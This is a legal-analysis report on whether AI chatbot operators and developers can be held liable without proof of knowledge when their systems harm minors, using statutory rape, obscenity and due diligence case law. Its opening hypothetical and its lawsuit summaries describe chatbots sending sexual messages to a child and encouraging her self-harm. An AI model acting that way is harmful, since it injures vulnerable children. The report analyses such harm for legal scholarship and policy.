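# Liability Without Proof of Knowledge for AI Providers Whose Systems Harm Minors

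## What it means to be liable without knowing

Strict liability requires no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness about at least one element of a wrong, such as a victim's age or a product's defect. It is rare in criminal law, where a prosecutor must usually prove a state of mind as well as an act. The best-known example is statutory rape. In many places, an adult who has sex with a child is guilty even if he reasonably believed the child was old enough. H2O's *Introduction to Statutory Rape (Oberman)*, part of an online law casebook, presents it as the one traditional strict liability crime that carries both a heavy penalty and moral condemnation. Could a legislature write a similar rule for companies whose AI systems harm minors?

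In a hypothetical case, a 14-year-old girl signs up for a chatbot service and enters a birth date that makes her 19. Over some weeks, without any employee reading the conversations, the system sends her sexual messages and later encourages her to hurt herself, which she does.

Many children could be in her position. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 percent use AI. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) records that the polling firm collected the answers in March 2026, reaching the children through parents on its regular panel. The figure covers all uses of AI, including homework help, so it indicates how many children could encounter such messages but not how many do.

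"The company didn't know" can mean at least four things here:

- Nobody knew her age. The company had a false birth date.
- Nobody knew of the output, because no person saw those messages.
- Nobody knew of the tendency, meaning that the system sometimes produces such messages in long conversations. (This one is often doubtful. Somebody may well have known.)
- Nobody knew of the harm until her parents found out.

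Lawyers break an offence into elements and ask about the state of mind for each, so a rule can be strict about one element and still require proof of fault for the rest. Australia's federal criminal code explicitly lets a law drop the fault requirement for one fact and set different requirements for others, as the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *3.1 Elements* explains. The department notes that offences that drop the requirement for some facts are far more common than offences that drop it for all. In *6.2 Absolute liability*, it gives the example of threatening a federal public official. The prosecutor must prove that the offender knew the victim was a public official, but it makes no difference whether he knew that the official worked for the federal government rather than a state.

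For chatbots, a statute might require proof that the company knew its system produced sexual content, but be strict about the user's age. That would catch an erotic role-play service that accepts whatever age users give. Another statute might require proof that the company knew the user was a child, but be strict about the output, which would catch a homework helper for schools whose filter fails one afternoon. Unless a debate about "strict liability for AI" specifies which element is strict, it is unclear which of these companies would be liable.

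### Four states of mind

The state of mind a prosecutor must prove is called the mental element, or mens rea. The standard American list comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks the four mental states on that list from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness, and negligence. Suppose a statute makes it an offence to supply sexual content through a chatbot to anyone under 18, and the only dispute is about the age of the girl who received it.

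Purpose is the hardest to prove. A person acts purposely about a result when he consciously aims to cause it, and about a surrounding fact, such as age, when he is aware of it or believes or hopes that it is true. A company that set out to attract children to sexual chat would meet this standard. The company in the example had no such aim, so it wins under this standard.

Knowledge means awareness of a fact or, for a result, awareness that it is practically certain to follow. Statutes sometimes require actual knowledge, meaning what the defendant knew rather than what it should have known. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he believes it does not exist. Courts often reach a similar result when a defendant deliberately avoids confirming something it believes is probably true, which is called wilful blindness.

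The company probably wins here too, at least on whether it knew this girl was a minor. It may be certain that thousands of its supposedly adult users are children and still have no reason to think that she, out of millions of users, is likely to be one of them. A prosecutor would reply that knowing many users are children is enough. That argument is more likely to succeed under a statute about supplying content "to minors" than under one about "a user known to be a minor", but it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

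Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the disregard is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Proving it depends on the company's own files. If its safety team had estimated that one in ten self-declared adults was under 18, and managers launched a romantic mode anyway, the prosecutor has a case. If nobody made the estimate, there was no conscious disregard, and the company probably escapes conviction. A recklessness standard can therefore reward a company for not finding out, a problem that recurs throughout this subject.

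Negligence removes that reward. It is failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and it covers risks the defendant never noticed but should have. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) could help a prosecutor argue that accepting a typed birth date is careless. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, and the institute concludes that age gating does not appear to be working. Some of those children may have used a parent's account without lying about their age. Even so, a company that knows of such findings will struggle to present an unchecked birth date as reasonable care. It could easily lose a civil negligence claim, where an ordinary lapse is usually enough, and still escape a criminal conviction, for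 which the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

When a statute mentions no state of mind, the *Model Penal Code* requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness. New Jersey enacted the same four states of mind, which Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) sets out, but chose a default more favorable to defendants. According to the text on LegalFix, courts there must read a criminal statute as requiring knowledge unless the legislature clearly indicated strict liability.

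### Strict liability, absolute liability and the defence of care

Suppose the legislature does say that the prosecutor need not prove the company knew the girl's age. The prosecutor must then prove that the content reached her and that she was 14. The company may still be able to raise its belief about her age as a defence, and the scope of that defence matters more to the company than the label "strict".

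The Supreme Court of Canada gave the clearest account of the options in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). A city had hired a contractor to dispose of its refuse, the contractor's dump polluted a creek, and prosecutors charged both. The court sorted offences into three groups. For true crimes, the prosecutor must prove a mental element. For strict liability offences, the prosecutor must prove only the act, and the defendant avoids conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. For absolute liability offences, proof of the act is enough, and no amount of care is a defence.

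The middle group allows what lawyers call a due diligence defence. The prosecutor must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant has to prove that it took care only on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The Supreme Court of Canada put this burden on the defendant because usually only the defendant knows what it did to prevent the breach, especially when it is a large and complex corporation. A company must show that it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to keep that system working. The court looks for that diligence in the people who direct the company, so showing that one engineer was careful is not enough.

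On those terms, the company that relied only on a birth-date box probably loses. A company that estimated ages from behaviour, tested its model with accounts that sounded like teenagers and followed up on doubtful cases would have a good chance of winning, even though this girl got through. Some statutes offer a narrower and more predictable verification defence to companies that use an approved or reasonable method of checking age. If the girl had got past an approved check with her sister's identity card, the company would win.

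Australia's strict liability looks similar to Canada's, but it comes with a defence of reasonable mistake of fact, and the code does not treat it as a kind of negligence (Attorney-General's Department, *6.1 Strict liability*). That defence suits a shopkeeper who looked at a customer and took her for 19. It is awkward for a company that signs up users automatically, because it is not obvious that anyone there held a belief about a particular underage user. The Canadian defence fits an automated service better because it takes systems into account.

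Under absolute liability, a company is liable whatever precautions it took. Even a company with the most careful age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age or age range) is as liable as a competitor that never asked users their age. The *Model Penal Code* allows absolute liability in statutes outside the Code only where the legislature's purpose to impose it plainly appears, and ordinarily downgrades the offence to a "violation", the lowest grade. American writers often apply the term "strict liability" loosely to offences that allow no defence of care. Absolute liability is best understood as the harshest form of strict liability.

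So far, only her age has been in dispute. If the output is disputed too, the comparison with statutory rape is weaker, because the man in a statutory rape case knows that he is having sex and is wrong about one fact, while the chatbot company did not know that this conversation was taking place. A law that copied statutory rape exactly would impose strict liability only as to age. The prosecutor would still have to prove the company's state of mind about the messages, and the company might well win because no employee saw them. To make the company liable, the legislature would have to go further than the old offence did, either by extending strict liability to the output or by making knowledge of the system's tendency sufficient.

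### Punishment, civil penalties and damages

The girl's story could lead to three kinds of case, which differ in who brings them, what that party must prove and what the company could lose.

A criminal prosecution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It can lead to a fine, prison for individuals if the statute covers them, and the stigma of a conviction. The fines can be small, as in the Canadian case, where the city faced at most $5,000 for a first offence. The same conduct can lead to both criminal and civil proceedings. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on June 1, 2026, and also has an investigation that grew to cover possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

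A state can also sue for civil penalties, which can be very large but carry no prison time, and it usually has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, 2026, under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports a claim of at least $2.035 billion and describes it as damages for Oregonians. Eight other states had filed their own suits in October, seeking changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it already has parental controls and other protections for young users. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state over harm to children on its platforms,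 according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

Oregon's suit also shows that a state may have little need for the girl's own case. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the filing. But the state does allege knowledge. In its announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), Rayfield says, "OpenAI knows that ChatGPT is harming children." This is an allegation that OpenAI knew of the tendency, the third item on the list above. It does not address whether anyone knew a particular child's age or read a particular chat.

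The girl and her parents could sue for damages. They must prove that she suffered harm and that the product caused it. In a negligence claim, they must also prove that the company was careless; in a strict product liability claim, they must instead prove that the product was defective. In either claim, the company will argue that she was already unwell, and causation may be the hardest part of the case. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI alone.

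A 2024 wrongful death suit concerning Character.AI was one of those that drew states' attention to the problem. The company runs companion chatbots, which sustain something like a personal relationship with the user. The suit alleged that its chatbots drew a child into a sexually exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. Several states then opened investigations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and a family that wins damages from a bankrupt company may collect very little.

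Liability without fault is old and fairly ordinary in the civil law of defective products, where the aim is to make the manufacturer pay for an injury instead of the victim. A criminal conviction also condemns the company. Condemning a company that did nothing careless needs a justification that compensating a child does not, so a civil precedent is weak support for a criminal statute.

### Operator and developer

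So far "the company" has meant a single company, but often there are two: the operator, which makes an AI system available to users, and the developer, which built the underlying model. "Provider" covers both. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a small companion app may run on a model rented from another company. In that case the operator has the girl's birth date and perhaps the chat logs. The developer may know from its own tests how the model behaves in sexual conversations but never learn that she exists.

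Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an advocacy piece, calls for a duty of care on both chatbot "developers and deployers", the latter being roughly what this report calls operators. The refuse case suggests a more precise test for who should be liable. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the city could not avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor, because the test was whether it could and should have controlled the activity at the point where the pollution occurred. A householder who merely paid to have rubbish taken away would not be guilty.

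Under that test, the operator is responsible for the age check because it decides who gets an account and what they must show. The developer has some control over the model's tendencies through training and testing, and the operator has some through filters and the choice of which features to turn on. The test is less useful for a model that anyone can download. Once someone else is running a copy, the developer controls neither the sign-up page nor the filter, and could have prevented the harm only before release.

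## Statutory rape and the mistaken belief about age

Liability for statutory rape is strict as to the child's age, but as to little else. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally had sex with the child. In *R v Brown (Northern Ireland)* (2013), a 17-year-old who had pleaded guilty to having sex with a 13-year-old girl argued on appeal that the prosecutor should have had to disprove a belief that she was 14 or over. The UK Supreme Court rejected his argument. Lord Kerr, following an earlier judge, still thought it wrong to call the offence absolute or strict, because the defendant must always have acted deliberately.

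A defendant who did not act has a defence even to a charge of statutory rape, as two cases in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *§ 948.02(2)* (2007) show. In both, the woman accused said that the minor had raped her. Wisconsin's supreme court held in *State v. Lackershire* that if this was true, she had committed no crime. In the earlier *State v. Olson*, an appeal court overturned an 18-year-old's conviction because the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that it could convict her only if the intercourse came about through her own acts or instructions.

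### An abduction and some scrap metal

The best-known precursor of the rule, *Regina v. Prince*, concerned abduction rather than sex. England's Court for Crown Cases Reserved decided it in 1875. Henry Prince was charged with taking an unmarried girl under 16 out of her father's possession against the father's will. The girl, Annie Phillips, was about 14, but she looked much older than 16 and had told Prince that she was 18. The jury found that he believed her and had good reason to, but fifteen of the sixteen judges upheld his conviction.

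Baron Bramwell, writing for six of the judges, held that taking a girl from her father was wrong in itself, and that a man who does it takes the risk that she is under 16. He would have acquitted a man who thought the father had agreed, or who did not know that anyone had charge of the girl, because that man would not have known he was doing the wrongful act.

Justice Blackburn, writing for eight judges, relied on the neighbouring sections of the statute. Sex with a girl under ten was a felony, and sex with a girl between ten and twelve was a lesser crime. Blackburn reasoned that if the prosecutor had to prove knowledge of age, a man who had sex with a girl of nine, reasonably believing she was just over ten, would escape both charges. He could not be convicted of the felony because he did not know she was under ten, or of the lesser crime because she was not in fact over ten.

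Justice Brett dissented alone. He pointed out that if the girl had been 18, Prince would have committed no crime and her father could not have sued him. Brett thought that a reasonable mistake of that kind excused a defendant on any criminal charge. His answer to Blackburn's puzzle was that a man who thinks the girl is eleven knows he is committing a crime, so he can fairly bear the risk that it is a worse one.

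Parliament partly adopted Brett's view in 1885, when it created a defence of reasonable belief for cases where the girl was between 13 and 15. It said nothing about such a defence for younger girls, and in *Brown* the UK Supreme Court treated that silence as deliberate.

The authority American courts favour on mistaken belief about age is a remark in Morissette v. United States, a 1952 theft case. Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range, believing that the military had abandoned them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because theft had always required criminal intent and Congress had not clearly removed the requirement. The opinion strongly defends the requirement of a guilty mind, but it also mentions "a few exceptions not relevant to our present problem". A footnote identifies these as including sex offences in which the victim's actual age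 decided the matter, whatever the defendant reasonably believed. The remark is dictum, which means that it was unnecessary to the decision and does not bind later courts.

### California allows the mistake, within limits

No American court had accepted a reasonable mistake about age as a defence to statutory rape until the Supreme Court of California did so in *People v. Hernandez* (1964), according to a case note of the time, *Reasonable Mistake as to the Age of the Prosecutrix*. Francisco Hernandez had been the companion of a young woman for several months when they had sex. She was 17 years and 9 months old, and the age of consent was 18. The trial judge refused to hear evidence that Hernandez reasonably believed she was at least 18.

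California's criminal code required a union of act and intent for every crime, and excused people whose mistake of fact showed that they had no criminal intent. The older cases avoided this rule by assuming that the man knowingly took a chance on the girl's age. The court agreed that a man who doesn't care how old she is has taken that chance, but said that a man with reasonable grounds for believing she is old enough has "subjectively eliminated the risk". If she misled him, in the court's view, learning her real age does not make his intent more wicked.

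The court also noted that the offence had changed since it adopted the strict rule in 1896. The age of consent was then 14, and the judges had spoken of protecting "infants". The same rule now applied to a woman three months short of adulthood.

Twenty years later, in *People v. Olsen* (1984), the same court, the Supreme Court of California, refused to go further. The girl was 13 years and 10 months old. She admitted telling the defendant that she was over 16, and conceded that she looked it. Witnesses gave very different accounts of whether she had been willing, but the appeal concerned only her age. The court held that a reasonable mistake about age was no defence to lewd conduct with a child under 14. Among other arguments, it pointed out that the legislature had made offenders who honestly and reasonably believed the child was 14 or older eligible for probation, which would be pointless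 if the same belief led to an acquittal.

Justice Grodin agreed about what the legislature meant, but it troubled him that a person with such a belief, and guilty of nothing else, could go to prison. He wrote that this "smacks of cruel or unusual punishment".

### Maryland and Wisconsin keep the strict rule

Raymond Garnett was 20 and had an IQ of 52. LexPlug's *Raymond Lennard Garnett v. State of Maryland* describes him as functioning socially and intellectually like a child of 11 or 12. The girl was 13. Garnett offered evidence that he had been told she was 16 and believed it, but the trial judge excluded that evidence. In 1993 Maryland's highest court upheld his conviction because the legislature had considered requiring a mental element as to age and had rejected it.

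In *Owens v. State* (1999), the Supreme Court of Maryland answered the remaining question of whether the constitution allowed such a law. A police officer on night patrol had found Timothy Owens, 18, and a girl getting dressed in the back of a parked car. She told the officer she was 16, as she had told Owens, but she was 13. The maximum sentence was 20 years. Owens's mistake about her age could affect only his sentence, and the judge took it into account. Owens received 18 months, all suspended except the 12 days he had already served, and had to register as a child sex offender.

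The court accepted that the Constitution limits strict liability. The U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished people with felony convictions for staying in the city without registering, even if they didn't know they had to. But the Maryland court distinguished merely being in a city from having sex with a young person, a deliberate act that ought to make anyone think about age. It added that Maryland had a compelling interest in protecting children, and that the strict rule served this interest by deterring adults and avoiding arguments at trial over how mature the child looked. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to a citation in the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Walker v. State* (2001).

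Owens argued that the statute irrebuttably presumed things about him and the girl. Maryland's judges had struck down a presumption of that kind before, in a horse-racing rule that treated a positive drug test as conclusive evidence that the trainer had known or been careless. The Supreme Court of Maryland replied that the rape statute presumed nothing, because the offence did not depend on the defendant's intent. On this reasoning, a legislature drafting an AI statute would be safer leaving knowledge out of the offence than requiring knowledge and then declaring that every operator has it.

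The Supreme Court of Wisconsin was even harder on the defendant in *State of Wisconsin v. Todd M. Jadowski* (2004). Jadowski was 35, and the girl was about five and a half months short of 16. According to the evidence he offered, she was a chronic runaway who told people she was 19, looked it, carried what appeared to be a state identity card showing that age, and said she was old enough to work as an exotic dancer. Jadowski argued that she had defrauded him, which he distinguished from making a mistake. The court held that her alleged fraud was no defence and that a jury deciding his guilt could not hear evidence of it.

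The judges relied mainly on the legislature's choices. One Wisconsin statute expressly rules out mistake about a minor's age as a defence, and others allow a defence of reasonable belief for different crimes against children but not for this one. The judges also thought that defendants could claim such a belief too easily. They admitted that the penalty, up to 30 years in prison, weighed against strict liability, which legislatures usually reserve for offences with fines or short jail terms, but they decided that the other considerations outweighed it.

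*Jadowski* should worry companies that check identity documents. Under a statute with Wisconsin's rule, if the girl in the earlier hypothetical had shown the chatbot service a convincing false identity card, the company still could not use its mistake about her age as a defense.

### A rule under attack

Carpenter (2003) argues in *On Statutory Rape, Strict Liability, and the Public Welfare Offense Model* that most states adopted the strict rule partly through misplaced reliance on a passing remark in a *Morissette* footnote. She counted 29 states with strict liability, 18 that mixed it with a mistake defence depending on the ages involved, and three that treated the offence like any other serious crime, though those counts are more than twenty years old. More fundamentally, she objects that courts have replaced blame with assumption of risk, so that the defendant is guilty because he chose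 a dangerous activity. She argues that this made some sense in 1952, when many kinds of sex were crimes, but makes less sense now that the U.S. Supreme Court has held, in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), that states may not criminalise private consensual sex between adults.

She is right about the footnote, though the outcomes in Owens and Jadowski would probably have been the same without it. Both courts cited it, but the Maryland court also listed nine decisions rejecting the same constitutional argument, and the Wisconsin court had an explicit statute to apply. Her point about risk is stronger, and it matters more for AI because running a chatbot is even less suspect than having sex.

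British judges partly retreated by another route. They presume that Parliament intends every serious offence to include a mental element unless it clearly says otherwise. In *B v DPP* (2000), the House of Lords applied the presumption to a boy of 15 accused of inciting a girl of 13 to an indecent act, and held that an honest belief that she was 14 or over would clear him. *R v K* (2001) extended this to indecent assault on a girl under 16. Parliament then rewrote the law, and its new offence of raping a child under 13 excluded the presumption. The defendant in *R v G* (2008) was 15. The girl was 12 and had told him she was 15, and the prosecution accepted that she had agreed. The Lords upheld his conviction. Lord Hoffmann wrote, in a passage the UK Supreme Court has quoted, that if you have sex with someone who is evidently a child or young person, you "take your chance on exactly how old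 they ...".

Elsewhere, courts have found the strict rule unconstitutional. In *R. v. Hess; R. v. Nguyen* (1990), Canada's Supreme Court held that Parliament could not expose a man to life imprisonment for sex with a girl under 14 while denying him any defence of mistake. By then Parliament had replaced the offence with a law that excuses a defendant who took all reasonable steps to find out the other person's age. Ireland's Supreme Court struck down a comparable offence in *CC v Ireland* (2006). Alaska's supreme court had required a mistake defence in 1978.

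Several American codes compromise, as the British Parliament did, by ruling out a defense of mistaken age only for the youngest victims. The *Model Penal Code* rules it out when the child is under 10. For older children, a defendant has a defense if he proves that he reasonably believed the child was old enough. Federal law, which applies in places like military bases and federal prisons, allows no such defense for children under 12, but lets a defendant prove a reasonable belief that a child aged 12 to 15 was at least 16.

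The usual justification for this compromise is that a small child's "obviously tender years," as *Hernandez* put it, rule out a reasonable mistake about age, so strict liability convicts hardly anyone who deserves to go free. This reasoning holds when people meet face to face, but it is weak for a text service, where an eight-year-old with a parent's account may type a few short messages that could have come from an adult in a hurry. A legislature that copied the lower age line for chatbots would therefore lack this justification, at least for services that cannot see or hear their users.

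### Do the reasons carry over to an AI operator?

Judges have given several reasons for convicting people who made reasonable mistakes about age, but these reasons are not equally strong when the defendant is an operator.

One argument for strict liability in statutory rape is that the adult can ask the other person's age and abstain if in doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed this in *X-Citement Video*, a case about sexual videos, when it remarked that the adult "confronts the underage victim personally". An operator doesn't meet its users, but it can ask all of them their age and has better means of checking than an individual does. It cannot eliminate errors, however. If 200,000 minors try to enter an adult service in a year and its age check stops 95 percent of them, which would be a good result, 10,000 still get in.

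*Hernandez* is little help to such an operator. A man with one partner may honestly think he has eliminated the risk, whereas an operator with millions of users knows that some of them are children and goes ahead. Whether that is worse depends on what the operator is offering. Carmakers also know that some of their customers will die in crashes, and nobody thinks this alone makes them criminals. A risk is reckless only if it is unjustifiable, and judging that requires considering the benefits of the activity and the cost of making it safer.

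Abstaining can also require an AI provider to give up more than a statutory rape defendant would. *Owens* quotes a law review note that contrasts a man who is unsure of his partner's age with a man who remarries because he reasonably believes that his wife is dead. By abstaining, the first man gives up nothing that society wants to encourage, while the second gives up a marriage. The operator of an erotic role-play service looks more like the first man. It can switch the feature off, and a legislature could plausibly accept that adults would lose something lawful that they enjoy. The operator of a general assistant is closer to the second man. It would have to turn away everyone whose age is in doubt, including adults without documents and teenagers who want help with algebra, and it still could not be certain of never harming a child.

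Bramwell's argument that the act is wrong anyway applies poorly to sexual content but fairly well to self-harm. Sending sexual messages to an adult who asked for them is ordinarily lawful. If the facts had been as the operator reasonably believed, it would have done nothing wrong, which was Brett's point about Prince. Encouraging a user to hurt herself is wrong whatever her age. A California appeal court relied on a similar distinction in a drugs case that *Olsen* discusses. Supplying marijuana was a crime whoever received it, and supplying it to a minor only increased the punishment, so the court refused to let a mistake about age protect a supplier who knew he was breaking the law. A legislature could follow that pattern by making it a crime for an operator knowingly or recklessly to let its system encourage suicide, whatever the user's age, and adding a heavier penalty if the user was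 a minor, even if the operator reasonably believed otherwise.

This version would not reach a company that neither knew nor should have known what its system would produce, but statutory rape does not reach a comparable defendant either. In his separate opinion in *Owens*, Judge Eldridge imagined a 20-year-old who passes out drunk and a 13-year-old who then engages in sexual activity with the unconscious person. He could not believe that the legislature meant to make the 20-year-old guilty, and he thought the offence had a mental element of a kind: the ability to appreciate that one is taking a risk.

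An operator whose model sends a sexual message that no employee wanted is not quite asleep in this sense, because it chose to release the model, knew roughly what sort of thing it was releasing, and profits from the time people spend talking to it. Unlike the man in any of these cases, it can also change the model's behaviour everywhere at once. If a filter fails in long conversations, engineers can repair it and protect children who use the system afterwards. This ability to redesign is the best argument for putting the risk on operators. But it supports liability for failing to redesign, which is a kind of carelessness, much more directly than liability for a first failure that nobody could have foreseen. A defender of strict liability has to add that courts are bad at telling the two apart, which may be true, particularly when the only people who understand the system work for the defendant.

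In *Owens*, the court worried that an undeveloped 13-year-old might have grown into a young woman by the time of trial, so the jury would judge the defendant's belief by how she looks in court. The evidence in a chatbot case doesn't change in this way. The conversation is normally in a log, the sign-up page is the same one that everybody saw, and the results of the age check are in a database. The company controls all of this evidence, which makes the prosecutor's job harder, but Canada's due diligence defence already deals with that by requiring the defendant to prove it took reasonable care. A legislature therefore need not abolish the mistake-of-age defence to solve the problem of proof.

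The argument from consent applies to AI almost unchanged, but it shows only that the child's agreement is invalid. Judges have long held that a child is too young to agree to sex, so it makes no difference that she was willing. A girl who accepts a chatbot's terms of service and asks it for sexual messages is in much the same position, and her request should not excuse the operator. The argument doesn't settle how to treat a defendant who reasonably thought he was dealing with an adult, whose agreement would have been valid. The *Hernandez* court complained that other courts had never explained what criminal intent such a defendant had.

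Fair warning is one reason to favour a strict rule for companies. Much of the constitutional argument in *Owens* and *Jadowski* depended on it, and a business with a legal department has more of it than an 18-year-old does. If a statute makes operators strictly liable for erotic chat with minors, they will know that before they launch.

The objection that punishing people without fault is unjust is also weaker when the defendant is a company. The Wisconsin court quotes law professor Herbert Packer's classic version, which holds that such punishment is unjust because it stigmatises someone who is not morally blameworthy, and useless because a person who did not know the relevant facts has shown no need of deterrence. Chief Judge Bell, dissenting in *Owens*, added that when the sex is undisputed, proof of the child's age leaves the defendant with no defence, and the presumption of innocence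 means little. A company cannot go to prison or feel shame, but it can pay a fine and pass the cost on, which is roughly how legislatures have long treated businesses that sell bad food. Packer's point about deterrence is weaker too, since a company that fears a fine may look for facts it would otherwise not have known. But if the statute also allows prosecutors to charge an executive or an engineer, the objection applies fully to those charges. A product manager facing years in prison because one age check in a million failed would be treated more unfairly than Jadowski, who at least chose to have sex with the victim.

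### "Done by a machine"

On August 25, 2025, the attorneys general of 44 American jurisdictions wrote to about a dozen technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the maker of Character.AI (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They were responding to the disclosure of internal Meta guidelines that had approved AI assistants flirting and role-playing romantically with children, some as young as eight. The attorneys general said they were "uniformly revolted" and that the conduct appeared to violate their criminal laws. They also said that conduct that would be unlawful or criminal if a human did it is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine".

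This sentence is hard to disagree with, as far as it goes. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, turns it into a rule that a provider should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice or guidance that would make a human liable. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, suggests thinking of the chatbot as the company's agent. He would also give the company any free speech defence that a human speaker would have.

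The best reply is that if a machine's involvement is no excuse, it should not add a burden either, so the mental element of the crime should carry over along with the act, as MacCarthy's free speech defences do. When a human sends sexual messages to a child, prosecutors must normally show that he knew what he was sending, and often that he knew or should have known who was receiving it. Someone whose letters were rewritten in the post without his knowledge would not be guilty of their contents. On this view, equal treatment could justify strict liability as to age, where the law already imposes it on humans, but not as to the system's output.

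The attorneys general could give a good answer, although they did not spell it out. A human always has a mind to examine, but a company that automates its conversations can ensure that no employee ever has a guilty mind. The more thoroughly it automates, the safer it becomes from liability, and a rule that simply copied the human mental element would reward this. But this answer shows only that prosecutors should look for fault in the decisions people at the company made about what to release, what to test and which complaints to ignore. Those decisions can involve knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Strict liability adds something only where there was no such fault, or where nobody can prove it.

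Meta's guidelines were a different kind of case. MacCarthy, citing Reuters, notes that the company had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children in a policy document, which it then apparently withdrew. Because people had written and approved that policy, a prosecutor with the document would hardly need a rule that removed the need to prove knowledge. The attorneys general did not ask for one, and their letter ends with a warning to companies that "knowingly harm kids".

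## Sexual material, free speech and the seller's knowledge

American legislatures can punish a grocer for selling contaminated food even if he didn't know it was contaminated. The First Amendment's protection of speech and the press prevents them from punishing a bookseller on the same terms for stocking an obscene book. If that protection also covers what chatbots write, it limits strict liability for AI companies more than any argument about fairness to defendants does.

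### A bookseller and a book he had not read

A California court gave Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old Los Angeles bookseller, 30 days in jail over a pulp novel he had never read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*. The city banned obscene books from any shop that sold books, and the state courts read the ban as requiring no knowledge of a book's contents. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959). It assumed that the novel was obscene and therefore unprotected by the First Amendment, but ruled for Smith because of the effect the ordinance would have on the sale of other books.

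The justices reasoned that a bookseller who can go to jail for a book he hasn't read will tend to sell only the books he has read. Because he can read only so many, customers would lose access to books that the state had no power to ban. The court wrote that the bookseller's burden "would become the public's burden". The city had compared its ordinance to food laws, which can hold a distributor liable even if he was careful. The court accepted that the Constitution lets legislatures make food distributors "the strictest censors of their merchandise". Strict food laws may lead a grocer to throw away good food, but they don't deprive customers of anything they have a constitutional right to buy.

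The ruling barred only laws with no mental element at all. The court addressed the concern that booksellers would lie about what they knew by saying that prosecutors could prove knowledge from the circumstances, without a witness who had seen the bookseller reading the book. It left open whether a state could require a bookseller to investigate further, or to explain why he had not. Justice Black, who thought the First Amendment forbade such prosecutions altogether, complained that legislatures could get round the decision by "adding a few new words to old censorship laws". He had a point, and anyone drafting an AI statute should consider carefully how to word its mental element.

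Unlike Smith, a chatbot operator cannot read what it supplies in advance, because a reply does not exist until a user asks for it. But it can have software screen every reply, so it can come closer than any bookseller to knowing everything it supplies. Screening software, however, can both miss unlawful replies and block harmless ones. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 would be unlawful to send to a minor, and that a filter catches all of those but also blocks 1 percent of harmless replies. It blocks about 100 harmless replies for each unlawful one. A company that faces prosecution for a single miss, but no penalty for blocking too much, will accept that ratio or a worse one. If it can't tell adults from children, its adult users lose the blocked replies too, which is close to what worried the court in *Smith*.

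### The boy at the counter and the girl on the tape

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a seller and upheld a New York law that made it a crime to knowingly sell anyone under 17 sexual pictures that were harmful to minors. The seller, Sam Ginsberg, owned a small shop on Long Island and was charged with selling "adult magazines" to a 16-year-old boy on two occasions, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Since the ruling, states have been able to keep some sexual material from children that they must let adults buy.

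New York defined "knowingly" broadly, covering a seller who had "reason to know" or grounds for a belief "which warrants further inspection or inquiry", as the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. United States District Court* (1988) later quoted it. The statute also effectively gave sellers an age-verification defence, since a court had to acquit a seller for "honest mistake" if he proved that he had made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to find out the buyer's true age.

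*Ginsberg* is therefore the closest thing to a model for a criminal law on sexual chat with minors, though the law it upheld did not impose strict liability. The prosecutor had to show that the seller at least had reason to know what was in the magazine, and a seller who was careful about the buyer's age could escape conviction.

The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) considered distributors again in *United States v. X-Citement Video*, a prosecution under a federal law against shipping sexual images of minors. Grammatically, the word "knowingly" in that law seemed to apply to the shipping and not to the performer's age. Seven justices applied it to age as well to save the law, because a statute that required no knowledge of the performers' ages "would raise serious constitutional doubts". Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the grammar did not allow this reading. The Eighth Circuit,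 a federal appeals court for several midwestern states, later quoted the majority's words about constitutional doubts.

The court gave distributors a protection that courts had often denied to men charged with statutory rape. Its reason was that a distributor, unlike the adult in the remark quoted earlier, does not meet the victim in person. The distributor has only an image, and the girl in it is "unavailable for questioning", in the words of the footnote that *Xcitement Video Footnotes* reprints.

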